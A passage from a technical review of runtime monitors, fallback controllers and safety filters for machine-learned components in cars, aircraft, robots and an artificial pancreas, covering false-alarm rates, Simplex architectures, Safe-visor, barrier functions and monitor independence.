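A monitor that rejected images at random would also find real errors in 20 percent of its rejections. The first two monitors were hardly better, and only the internal one was clearly better than random. The monitors caught largely different errors, so combining them more than doubled the number caught, but the combination also rejected nearly two-fifths of the correct results. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability, the share of time the system can be used, is still too low for safety-critical deployment.

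The ranking changed on corrupted images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of images, and the internal monitor caught only 6 percent of those errors. The input monitor caught all of them, but only by rejecting every image. It also rejected nearly every image under light noise, when the network was still right on two-thirds of them. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the input monitor caught 16 percent of the errors.

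Detecting a missed object is harder still, because the detector produces no suspicious output to examine. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored the internal activity of a network that finds road users in laser scans. They used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. In 15 percent of the 6,019 test frames, the network missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car.

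When set to catch 95 percent of the frames with a missed object, a monitor that looked at one frame at a time also raised an alarm on 82 percent of the frames without one. Using four frames, which span 1.5 seconds, reduced this false alarm rate to 76 percent. Lowering the detection target to 50 percent helped more, giving a false alarm rate of 24 percent. The network's own confidence score did worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects that the network detects with high confidence.

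Not every perception error is dangerous. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error, and how much speed it would lose because of objects that were not there. On two driving datasets, 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. An alarm that correctly reports a network error can therefore still interrupt a safe journey.

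### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better monitor could raise mostly false alarms, because dangerous errors are rare. Suppose a perception network makes one dangerous error in 10,000 frames, and a monitor detects 95 percent of these errors but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other frames. In a million frames, the monitor would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous errors and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one in a hundred of its alarms would be real.

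In general, if *p* is the share of frames with a dangerous error, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Perfect detection would raise the probability that an alarm is real only from 0.94 to 0.99 percent. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but the false-alarm rate *f* would have to fall to about one in 10,000 before half the alarms were real. The laser-scan monitor had a false-alarm rate of 76 percent at the same level of detection, although its task was to flag every miss in the corridor, dangerous or not.

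At ten frames a second, the monitor in the example would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If each alarm handed control to the fallback for ten seconds, the fallback would be driving about half the time, and a car whose fallback is to stop would hardly move. The monitor would also miss a dangerous error about every five and a half hours, so the car would not be very safe even with the fallback driving so often.

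### Waiting for the alarm to persist

Engineers usually reply that a monitor need not react to a single frame. In the taxiing system, He and Schumann tolerate short, infrequent violations of most rules because otherwise "too many false alarms occur". If the monitor in the example hands over only after three alarms in a row, and false alarms on successive frames are unrelated, a needless handover happens about once in a million frames, or once every 28 hours instead of every ten seconds.

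The count delays a real intervention by two frames, or 0.2 seconds. The car that was heading for the wall at 20 metres per second and stopped a metre short would start braking 4 metres later and hit the wall at about 7 metres per second. The designer would have to add 4 metres to the handover distance, which seems a small drawback.

But false alarms on successive frames are usually related, because consecutive images look alike and a shadow or dirt on the lens doesn't disappear in a tenth of a second. Suppose the overall false alarm rate is still 1 percent, but a frame that follows a false alarm has an 80 percent chance of producing another. A new series of false alarms then begins every 50 seconds on average, and 64 percent of them last three frames or more, so the car hands over needlessly every 78 seconds on average. Reducing this to about once a day would mean requiring 35 alarms in a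 row before a handover, which adds a delay of 3.4 seconds, or 68 metres at that speed.

The laser-scan results suggest that this pessimistic case is closer to reality. In one version of the monitor, lengthening the window from one frame to eight (3.5 seconds) lowered the false alarm rate at 95 percent detection only from 83 to 77 percent. That monitor used a learned model of the sequence instead of a simple count, but it should still have filtered out unrelated false alarms easily.

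How long a monitor can wait also depends on the machine. The floating limiter allowed a tenth of a second in its pitch setting, while the slowly taxiing aircraft could drift for ten seconds. A persistence count ignores any error shorter than the count. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, consider this acceptable in a well-designed system, where one wrong output should not cause an accident by itself. They consider persistent errors more dangerous because another part may fail in the meantime.

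### Several time scales at once

A designer can use different delays for different kinds of fault. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (Liu, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) recommended monitoring the F-15 network over several time scales, because it may take a while to recognise that a disturbance is temporary, but an extreme one needs an immediate response. The paper's novelty detector therefore used both how unusual the data were and how long they stayed unusual.

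Kaakai and Raffi propose three monitors that run together. The first checks whether the present output is within its limits. The second examines recent outputs for patterns that no single output can reveal, such as an oscillation. The third extends the current trend to predict whether the output will soon cross a limit. The second monitor would be suited to detecting the F-15's roll oscillation. He and Schumann's work includes a similar check, which looks for oscillations in the frequencies of the steering error.

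The evidence for the full scheme is thin. Kaakai and Raffi tested only the monitor of the present, on a Renault system that inspects photographs of welds. On 11,000 images, the monitor detected 90 to 100 percent of those that were blurred, dark or overexposed, and 68 to 79 percent of its alarms were correct. But the test counted an alarm as correct if the image was degraded, whether or not the system had misjudged the weld. In a factory with a smaller proportion of bad images than the test set, a smaller share of the alarms would be correct. *TRIM* offers some support for looking ahead, since its monitor predicted misses half a second in advance about as well as it detected current ones. Yatbaz and colleagues caution that some of this success may come from misses that had already begun and continued. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor for automated vehicles that compares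 different perception models and checks for unfamiliar scenes, but its evaluation so far is qualitative and covers each part separately.

A system can also reduce needless handovers by acting on an alarm only when an error could be dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues describe research in which errors in an obstacle detector endangered a car only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. If a car spent 5 percent of its time in such situations and false alarms were spread evenly, ignoring alarms at other times would remove 95 percent of the needless handovers. The car can measure its speed at the wheels, but it often gets the distance to other vehicles from the detector that the monitor checks. A radar could supply that distance separately, as long as it doesn't fail in the same conditions as the detector.

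## What takes over, and when does the learned part get control back?

A needless handover does little harm if the fallback controller can carry on with the job and soon returns control. In the original Simplex design, the fallback pursued the same task as the primary controller, but less well, as Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*. Many later fallbacks only keep the system out of danger, for example by braking, circling or switching off a pump. A fallback with this narrower job can rescue the system from more states, which gives the primary controller more freedom. But useful work stops while the fallback has control, so the system needs a good rule for handing control back.

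### Protecting a controller while it learns

Some of the actions that a reinforcement learning controller tries while it learns could wreck a real machine. In *Safe exploration for reinforcement learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) proposed adding a "safety function" that rates how safe a state is and a "backup policy" that leads the machine from a critical state back to a safe one. They also devised a way to explore level by level, so that the learner could gather a broad range of observations within the safety limits. They tested the method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine.

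The safety function and backup policy do the same jobs as a monitor and fallback, but for a controller that is still learning. A safety function that covers every state is hard to write for an unfamiliar environment. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that works without one.

Jeremy Gillula and Claire Tomlin derived the boundary of the safe region from a model of the machine. A computer works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which a disturbance within known limits, such as wind, could force the machine into one of them whatever the controller does. The learning controller may do anything outside this unsafe set, but a safe controller takes over at the edge of that set. Gillula's thesis, *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, applied the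 method to a simulated pendulum and to a real quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, which had to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how the vehicle moved.

The larger the assumed disturbance, the less freedom the learner gets. Suppose a quadrotor is descending at 2 metres per second, and its safe controller can slow the descent by 4 metres per second squared in still air. If the wind may cancel half of that, the safe controller needs 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop the descent. If measurements suggest that the wind cancels at most 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs only 0.57 metres, so the learner can descend about 0.43 metres further before the safe controller must take over.

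In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) let the system learn the worst disturbances during flight. The quadrotor learned an altitude controller that outperformed their hand-tuned one, and it stayed safe throughout. But safety now depends on the learned limit being right. If the wind in the example actually cancelled 1.5 metres per second squared, the quadrotor would need 0.8 metres to stop and would hit the ground at about 1.1 metres per second. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, describes the same dilemma, in which tight limits reduce performance but inaccurate learned limits may fail to keep the system safe.

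Akametalu's (2017) slides describe a demonstration in which a quadrotor started with a controller that did nothing. It dropped at once, and the safe controller took over. The quadrotor then began to experiment, and after about a minute it could roughly follow the planned changes in height.

Calculating the unsafe set is slow because the computer divides the range of every state variable into small steps and works through every combination. With 100 steps per variable, two variables give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* cites one such computation that took three days.

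### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, once the fallback controller took over, the primary controller stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). This was acceptable for engineers testing new factory software, but a robot's mission would end at the first alarm if it worked this way.

Neural Simplex automatically returns control to the primary controller, a neural network. Its monitor simulates each command one step ahead and classifies it as unrecoverable if it would take the system out of the recovery region. If the neural network outputs an unrecoverable command, the fallback takes over.

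The simplest return rule gives control back as soon as the network proposes a recoverable command. Hobbs and colleagues call this design unlatched. Control can then flip back and forth, because the network may steer the system straight back to the boundary that the fallback has just moved it away from. A latched design keeps the fallback in charge until the system meets a separate, stricter condition.

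Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the network. Under the first, the monitor simulates several steps with the network in control and returns control only if the network would propose no unrecoverable command in that time. Under the second, the system must be a set distance inside the switching boundary. A poorly chosen condition can waste time but can't make the system unsafe, because the one-step test still checks every command.

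The designers used the second rule for a simulated rover that has to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. The rover travels at up to 0.8 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it can stop within 0.2 metres. It must stay at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the designers allow another centimetre for gaps between its 32 distance sensors. When the rover is at full speed, the fallback therefore takes over if the next step would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five steps at full speed.

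The fallback brakes to a stop, picks a safe direction at random, turns, and drives that way until the return condition holds or it has to brake again. The fallback took over in only 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. In those runs it was in control for about 16 seconds on average, longer than the roughly 14 seconds the network needed by itself for an average run.

The second case study was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar dangerously, and the controller cannot take back a dose, so the fallback can only switch off the pump. To check a dose proposed by the network, the monitor simulates the patient receiving no further insulin afterwards. It classes the dose as unrecoverable if blood sugar would fall below 4 millimoles per litre. A patient with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin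 for long, so too long a delay in returning control is also dangerous. The recovery region does not cover this risk because it is defined only by low blood sugar.

### Retraining after an intervention

Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the fallback is in control. At each step, the network still proposes a command, but the system only simulates its effect, so the network can learn from dangerous commands without carrying them out. The network receives a large penalty for an unrecoverable command and a reward based on performance for any other command.

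For the rover, this produced about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its protection from 1,000 starting points, and compared retraining with simply continuing the original training:

| Network | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that reached the target | Runs that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| After 71,000 more ordinary updates | 108 | 668 | 224 |
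| After 3 million more ordinary updates | 78 | 879 | 43 |
| After 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 970 | 22 |

Retraining worked better because it concentrated on situations where the network had failed, especially those near the switching boundary. Ordinary training started from random positions and spent much of its time on easy cases. But the obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, so the table does not show how much retraining would help with obstacles in new places.

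Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network that controlled the artificial pancreas. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600. Without protection, the original network proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained one in none. The simulated patient was easier to predict than a real one because it followed a simple model without random variation, and the controller could observe its whole state, including the amount of insulin under the skin.

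A network protected by a fallback during training can fail to learn to avoid unsafe commands. Phan and colleagues trained controllers for an inverted pendulum in two ways. In the first, whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable command, the fallback's command replaced it and became the training example. In the second, the network received a penalty for its own command, and the fallback ended the run safely. After a million training steps, networks trained the first way proposed an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average. Those trained the second way never did so in tests of 500 steps. The result was the same with two learning algorithms. The pendulum is a simple task, but the experiment gives a good reason not to remove a monitor just because a network trained safely with it in place.

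### Checking the plan instead of the fallback

Neural Simplex still needs a fallback that engineers have verified beforehand. For a complicated machine, the best available fallback may itself be a neural network. For example, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a backup policy that moves a robot away from moving obstacles (*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, 2024). The robot's joints stay within their motion limits under either policy, but the risk of a collision is only estimated.

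*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to prove a system safe even when its fallback controller is unverified. The monitor checks each plan the fallback produces instead of relying on a proof about the fallback.

Suppose a car is approaching a wall. The primary controller proposes holding the speed for one cycle. The fallback controller adds the commands it would give if it took over next, such as braking until the car stops. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the car stops short of the wall in the simulation, the monitor stores the sequence and carries out the first command. In the next cycle, the two controllers propose a new sequence. If the new sequence would end in a crash, the monitor rejects it and carries out the next command of the stored sequence, which is to brake.

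The system can tolerate a fallback that is wrong or produces nothing in any cycle, because a checked plan is already in memory. The monitor needs a time limit so that it can stop an unfinished check and use the stored plan. When a later proposal passes the check, the primary controller regains control.

A stored plan must be permanently safe, meaning it keeps the system safe at every step and would continue to do so if its last command repeated forever. If the stored plan is permanently safe now, the system will stay safe, because what remains of the plan after each step is also permanently safe, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe plan.

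The safety guarantee holds only if the initial state allows a permanently safe plan and someone supplies one before the primary controller issues its first command. Mehmood and colleagues started their simulated robots at rest, so the first plan was to apply no acceleration. For aircraft already in flight, the first plan was for each to circle clockwise forever.

In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times, and all the robots arrived. They had to stay at least 1.7 units apart and came no closer than 1.724.

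The aircraft simulations used a detailed model of the F-16. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. When three aircraft flew towards the same point and followed the networks directly, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for 15.

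The monitor also reduced needless manoeuvres. The networks alone sent four aircraft on wide detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. With Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft flew straighter courses and came within 1,600 feet of one another.

This freedom requires computing power. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Checking 30 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 8 seconds, but the system chose new commands every 2 seconds. A separate processor for each aircraft would cut the time to about half a second. If a check does not finish in time, the aircraft can safely continue with the stored plan, though their performance suffers.

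The proof also depends on the model. In the F-16 tests, the simulated aircraft moved exactly as the monitor predicted. For the robots, Mehmood and colleagues also tried an uncertain model, which requires the monitor to check every state the robots might reach. The check took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots. But the range of possible positions grew with each step of the plan, because a fixed list of commands does not correct for errors along the way.

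### Accepting a small risk

Some disturbances have no firm upper limit. If a strong enough gust is always possible, however unlikely, no command is certain to be safe, and a monitor that required certainty would reject every command. Zhong and colleagues' Safe-visor design instead keeps the probability of breaking a safety rule below a limit that the designer sets for the whole mission.

A "safety advisor" serves as the fallback and chooses the command most likely to keep the system safe. The monitor, or "supervisor", estimates the total risk if it accepts the primary controller's next command and the advisor controls the system from then on. In simplified form, the estimate is

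*E* = 1 − *S*<sub>past</sub> × *S*<sub>future</sub>

where *S*<sub>past</sub> is the probability that a system given the commands accepted so far would have stayed safe, and *S*<sub>future</sub> is the probability that it will stay safe for the rest of the mission. The monitor accepts the command if *E* is no greater than the limit.

Risk from earlier commands counts toward the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1 percent and earlier commands carried a combined risk of 0.04 percent. A new command with a future risk of 0.05 percent gives *E* = 1 − 0.9996 × 0.9995, or about 0.09 percent, so the monitor accepts it. If the future risk were 0.07 percent, the monitor would reject the command, although it might have accepted the same command earlier in the mission.

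Safe-visor can also enforce rules that depend on what has already happened. In one case study, a simulated electric motor had to keep its current and speed within set ranges for seven minutes. Once its speed entered a narrow central band, a stricter speed limit applied from then on. A neural network controlled the motor, and the permitted risk of breaking these rules was 0.1 percent.

Without protection, the network's commands broke the rules in every run. With Safe-visor, there were no violations in 100,000 runs, and the monitor accepted 84.73 percent of the network's commands. By the 3/*T* rule, this result puts the risk of a violation below about 0.003 percent, far less than the permitted 0.1 percent. The monitor was therefore stricter than necessary and may have rejected some harmless commands.

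Each decision took about 0.38 milliseconds, because the computer had done most of the calculation in advance. It had divided the motor's possible speeds and currents into a grid of 1,600 cells. A finer grid gives a tighter estimate of the risk but takes longer to process. As with reachable sets, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Zhong and colleagues reduce this problem by using a simplified model with fewer variables and adding an allowance for the difference between it and the full model.

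### Correcting a command instead of switching

A fallback that brakes at full strength jolts the passengers, and repeated switching can wear out the brakes. Hobbs and colleagues call this uneven behaviour "chatter". A safety filter can often avoid it by correcting the command instead of switching to a fallback.

Phan and colleagues describe how a shield in reinforcement learning replaces any action that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. A computer builds the shield from the rule, written in formal logic, and a model of how the system behaves. For example, if a warehouse robot moves between numbered squares, the computer can work out in advance which moves from each square would leave the robot with no safe move later. Shields work with a finite list of states and actions, so an engineer has to divide continuous quantities such as speed into ranges before using one.

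Other safety filters work directly with continuous commands. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added a "safety layer" to a learned controller for systems such as data-centre cooling. The layer calculates each correction with a single formula, based on a linear approximation of the system. This approximation is learned from past data, so engineers don't have to write down a model. But Phan and colleagues note that it prevents a formal guarantee of safety.

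A barrier-function filter can give such a guarantee if engineers have a good model. They first define a function *h*(*x*) that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. For a system that moves according to *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, the filter then solves this problem in every cycle:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖² over all available commands *u*, subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

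The first part selects the command closest to the desired one. In the barrier condition, the term with ∇*h* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition limits how fast the system can approach the edge of the safe set, and this limit falls to zero at the edge.

Take a car travelling at speed *v*, a distance *d* from an obstacle, with brakes that can slow it by *b*. The distance it has to spare is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). If *u* is the car's acceleration, *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *vu*/*b*. With α(*h*) = *kh*, where *k* is a constant, the barrier condition becomes

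*u* ≤ *b*(*kh*/*v* − 1)

At 10 metres per second, with *b* = 5 metres per second squared and *k* = 1 per second, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to obstacle | Distance to spare (*h*) | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the primary controller keeps commanding a constant speed, the filter starts to intervene at 20 metres. The braking builds up gradually to about 3.7 metres per second squared, then eases as the car slowly approaches the obstacle. (A real design would subtract a safety gap from *d*.) The switching design with ten checks a second let the same car keep its speed until the gap was 11 metres, then braked at the full 5 metres per second squared. Raising *k* to 5 delays the filter's first intervention to 12 metres and makes its braking more abrupt,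 so the designer can use *k* to set how early and how gently the filter brakes.

Choosing *h* is the difficult part. If *h* were the distance *d*, its rate of change would be −*v*, which doesn't contain the command *u*, so the filter could not satisfy the condition by braking. Each safe state must also have an available command that satisfies the condition. In the example, full braking always does. Hobbs and colleagues identify the main challenge for a complicated machine as finding a large safe set with this property.

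Mehmood and colleagues also object that in some cycles the optimisation may have no solution, or the computer may solve it badly, leaving the filter without a safe command. Black-Box Simplex would still have its stored plan. The problem is minor for a car with one command and one obstacle, because the solution is just the lower of the desired acceleration and the limit. It becomes more serious with many robots and nonlinear constraints.

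### What each approach costs

The tests used different tasks, so their figures can't rank the designs, but they do show where the costs fall:

| Approach | Model needed | Performance lost | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances | More when the assumed disturbances are larger | Up to days beforehand |
| Neural Simplex | A verified fallback and a prediction one or more steps ahead | Fallback took over in 4.6% of rover runs, for about 16 seconds each | A short simulation each cycle, plus retraining |
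| Black-Box Simplex | A simulator accurate over the whole plan | Ten rejected plans in the test with 12 robots | About 2 ms for seven robots, much more for aircraft |
| Safe-visor | Equations of motion and probabilities of disturbances | 15% of the motor network's commands rejected | A grid beforehand, then 0.38 ms per command |
| Shield | A finite model of states and actions | Depends on how coarsely the model divides the states | Mostly beforehand |
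| Barrier-function filter | Equations of motion and a suitable *h* | Smaller corrections that start earlier | A small optimisation each cycle |

An engineer with a simple, trustworthy fallback has little reason to use the more complex methods. Black-Box Simplex suits complicated vehicles with a good simulator, and Safe-visor suits noisy systems with few variables. A barrier-function filter is attractive where passengers would notice every switch between controllers.

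All these guarantees, like the original recovery region, depend on a model. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, the car needs about 17 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and both the switch at 11 metres and the stored braking plan come too late. The barrier filter starts at 20 metres, but its calculation of *h* is also wrong.

One remedy, as in RSimplex, is to check the model during operation. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes software that proves a controller safe for a given model and then generates a monitor from the proof. This monitor can serve as a verified "safety sandbox" around a reinforcement learning controller. A later extension steers the system back towards safety when its behaviour leaves the range that the model describes well. Such a check would detect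 weak brakes only after the car had used them, so the designer still has to leave a margin.

### A person as the fallback

An automatic fallback can stop a delivery van in front of an obstacle, but it may not be able to decide how to continue. In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues gave this decision to a remote safety driver. They developed their system for vans that drive themselves to meet a postal worker between delivery rounds.

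The van's onboard monitor calculates a safe zone from the speed and steering angle, based on the path the van would need for braking. If laser scanners detect an obstacle inside the zone, the van makes an emergency stop. It also stops if a camera image is too blurred. The remote driver sees the camera images, the laser measurements and the safe zone on a screen, and can choose among five modes:

- In fully autonomous driving, the van drives itself with a wide safe zone.
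- In limited autonomous driving, it drives more slowly with a smaller zone, under the remote driver's supervision.
- In remote manual driving, the remote driver controls the van.
- In in-place manual driving, a person in the van drives.
- In an emergency stop, the van brakes and remains stationary.

Only a safety driver can release the emergency stop. In the planned scenario, the van stops at a narrowing in the road because an obstacle is inside its safe zone. The remote driver judges that the van can pass and selects limited autonomous driving. Later, children run into the road, and the remote driver waits until they have left before restarting the van. When leaves cover a camera, the remote driver can't clear them remotely and asks the postal worker to remove them.

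This division suits how quickly the van and the remote driver can each act. At 20 kilometres per hour, the van travels almost 3 metres in half a second, so a remote driver watching delayed video might brake too late. The van therefore brakes by itself, and the remote driver makes the slower decision about when it can continue. But at the narrowing, the remote driver also shrinks the monitor's safe zone, which gives less protection if the driver misjudges the gap.

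Aniculaesei and colleagues tested parts of the scenario with a model car and with a full-size van on a test track in Braunschweig. They drove the van towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 kilometres per hour and adjusted the monitor until the van stopped at least a metre away. After they filtered out false laser readings, the van completed several laps without a needless stop. They tested the camera check by hanging a cloth in front of the lens.

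The tests show that the parts can work together, but they give little evidence of reliability. The engineers tuned the monitor on the same kind of test they used to judge it, did not test the van with moving obstacles and did not run the full scenario on the track. They report no measurements of the remote driver's reaction time or of connection delays.

The number of alarms limits how many vehicles one driver can supervise. If each van stopped once an hour and the driver needed three minutes to assess and restart it, 20 vans would take up all of the driver's time. If several vans stopped together, all but one would have to wait in the road, and a sudden fog could stop the whole fleet at once.

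## How independent is the monitor of the component it watches?

A monitor is useful only if it works when the learned component fails. Engineers try to ensure this by giving the monitor its own computer, program, sensors or development team. Each separation removes a possible cause of both parts failing at once, such as a shared processor or programming error. The failures would be statistically independent if the monitor were no more likely to fail when the learned component has just failed than at any other time, but none of these separations achieves that.

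Suppose different teams build a perception network and its monitor, which run on different computers and use different sensors. In clear weather, which makes up 90 percent of driving, each misses one obstacle in 10,000. In fog, which makes up the rest, each misses one in 100. On average, each misses about one obstacle in 900, and multiplying these averages gives a joint miss rate of about one in 840,000. The true rate is about one in 100,000, even if their misses are unrelated within each kind of weather, because nearly all joint misses happen in fog.

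Two sensors with nothing in common can still perform poorly in the same situations. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl, list this among the reasons to doubt a monitor.

### Separate hardware

In a basic Simplex system, the monitor, the fallback controller and the untrusted program may all run on one processor. If they do, an operating system freeze also stops the fallback controller. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that even a formally verified safety program is then vulnerable to errors in the operating system or the microprocessor.

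Bak and colleagues' System-Level Simplex moves the protective parts into dedicated hardware. This hardware does not use the main operating system, so a crash of that system cannot stop it. Software tools build and check a description of the architecture, then generate code in VHDL, a language for specifying digital circuits. Bak and colleagues applied the method to an inverted pendulum and a cardiac pacemaker, and tested it by injecting faults.

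Members of the same group then studied deliberate attacks in *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012). The paper cites the Stuxnet worm, which had shown that industrial control systems were open to outside attack. Attackers are a particular problem for independence because they can cause two failures that would rarely coincide by accident.

### Two domains on one chip

A small robot may not have the space or power for a second computer. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a design by Federico Nesti and colleagues at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa that therefore puts the monitor and the component it watches on one chip. The design relies on a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it into virtual machines.

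One virtual machine, the learning domain, runs the neural network under Linux. The other, the safe domain, reads the sensors needed for safety, drives the motors and contains the monitor and the fallback controller. The hypervisor gives each domain its own processor cores and memory. It also divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth, so that heavy computation in one domain does not slow the other. The neural network can send its commands only to the safe domain, which controls whether they reach the motors.

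The first test used a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a horizontal arm that a motor rotates. A small neural network balanced the rod. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked whether the state was inside an ellipsoid like the one in the original Simplex design, and whether a fresh command had arrived from Linux. After a strong push, the network began to drive the pendulum towards instability, and the monitor switched to the fallback controller. The network regained control once *x*<sup>T</sup>*Px*, which equals 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid, fell below 0.1.

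In 10,000 measurements, the round trip through the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, against a limit of 4 milliseconds. By the 3/*T* rule, 10,000 cycles with none late show only that fewer than about one in 3,300 is late. At 250 cycles a second, that could still mean a late command every 13 seconds. The design tolerates this because the fallback takes over when a command is missing.

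The monitor did not predict where the network's next command would lead, because time and computing resources were too limited. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a stability guarantee requires this prediction. They relied instead on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true recovery region. The omission caused no failure in their experiments.

The second test used a rover that drove itself along a corridor about 2 metres wide. A laser scanner measured distances ten times a second. As an obstacle came closer, the monitor limited the rover's speed first to 1.5 and then to 1 metre per second, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The engineers created three dangerous situations:

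- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. It slowed in stages and stopped before the wall.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scanner cycle.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more than usual, but the monitor slowed it near the walls, and it finished the course without an emergency stop.

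Isolation added almost no delay on the rover. A message passed from one domain to the other and back within 10 microseconds in more than 99 percent of 10,000 trials. The safety evidence is weaker, since Nesti and colleagues report only individual runs and give no failure rate. The simulated attack also used a speed multiplier that the engineers had built in for the purpose, so it tested the speed limits but not whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor. Three of the seven authors have financial interests in the company that makes the hypervisor.

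The two domains also share information. The safe domain reduces the laser readings to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side, and both the monitor and the neural network use them. If the scanner misses a glass door, for example, the network may drive towards it and the monitor will not intervene. Nesti and colleagues argue that such a miss would typically require a sensor malfunction or deliberate deception, and they recommend a separate check for sensor faults.

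### Separate people

A team that overlooks a hazard when it designs the learned component may overlook it again when it designs the monitor. The National Academies therefore recommend keeping the people who verify a system apart from those who specify and build it, and having them collect their own test data. They also suggest that several teams write requirements independently, because agreement between them is a sign the requirements are valid. ELEKTRA's two programming styles had a similar purpose. But teams may also agree because they all overlooked the same thing.

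Aviation standards apply "independence" to both people and equipment. In DO-178C (2011), the main guidance for aircraft software, independent verification means that someone other than the developer checks the work. The guidance separately requires that the failure a monitor protects against must not also disable the monitor. Developers may use a less strict process for the monitored function if the monitor meets this condition, covers the faults it is supposed to detect, and was developed under the strict process that the worst failure calls for. The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269, a runtime assurance standard for aircraft, similarly separates trusted protective parts from a complex function that developers cannot fully verify.

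DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software. A developer who meets its conditions has removed some common causes of failure but still has no figure for how often the monitor and the monitored function would fail together.

### When a better controller is harder to protect

Developers who want to retrain a learned component without repeating the safety argument would measure the monitor's miss rate once, then multiply it by each new version's rate of dangerous errors.

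*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this reasoning in a driving simulator. The researchers, from the University of Florence and City, University of London, trained a neural network to drive by reinforcement learning and saved five versions during training. The monitor used no machine learning. It tracked obstacles with its own laser scanner and braked if the car came too close to one for its speed. It therefore differed from the network in sensor, program and method.

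Each version drove 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four sets of random events. The trips first ran without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same trips with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented.

The fifth version was the safest driver without a monitor, and the second version was the next safest. With the monitor, the order was reversed at every level of traffic:

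| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
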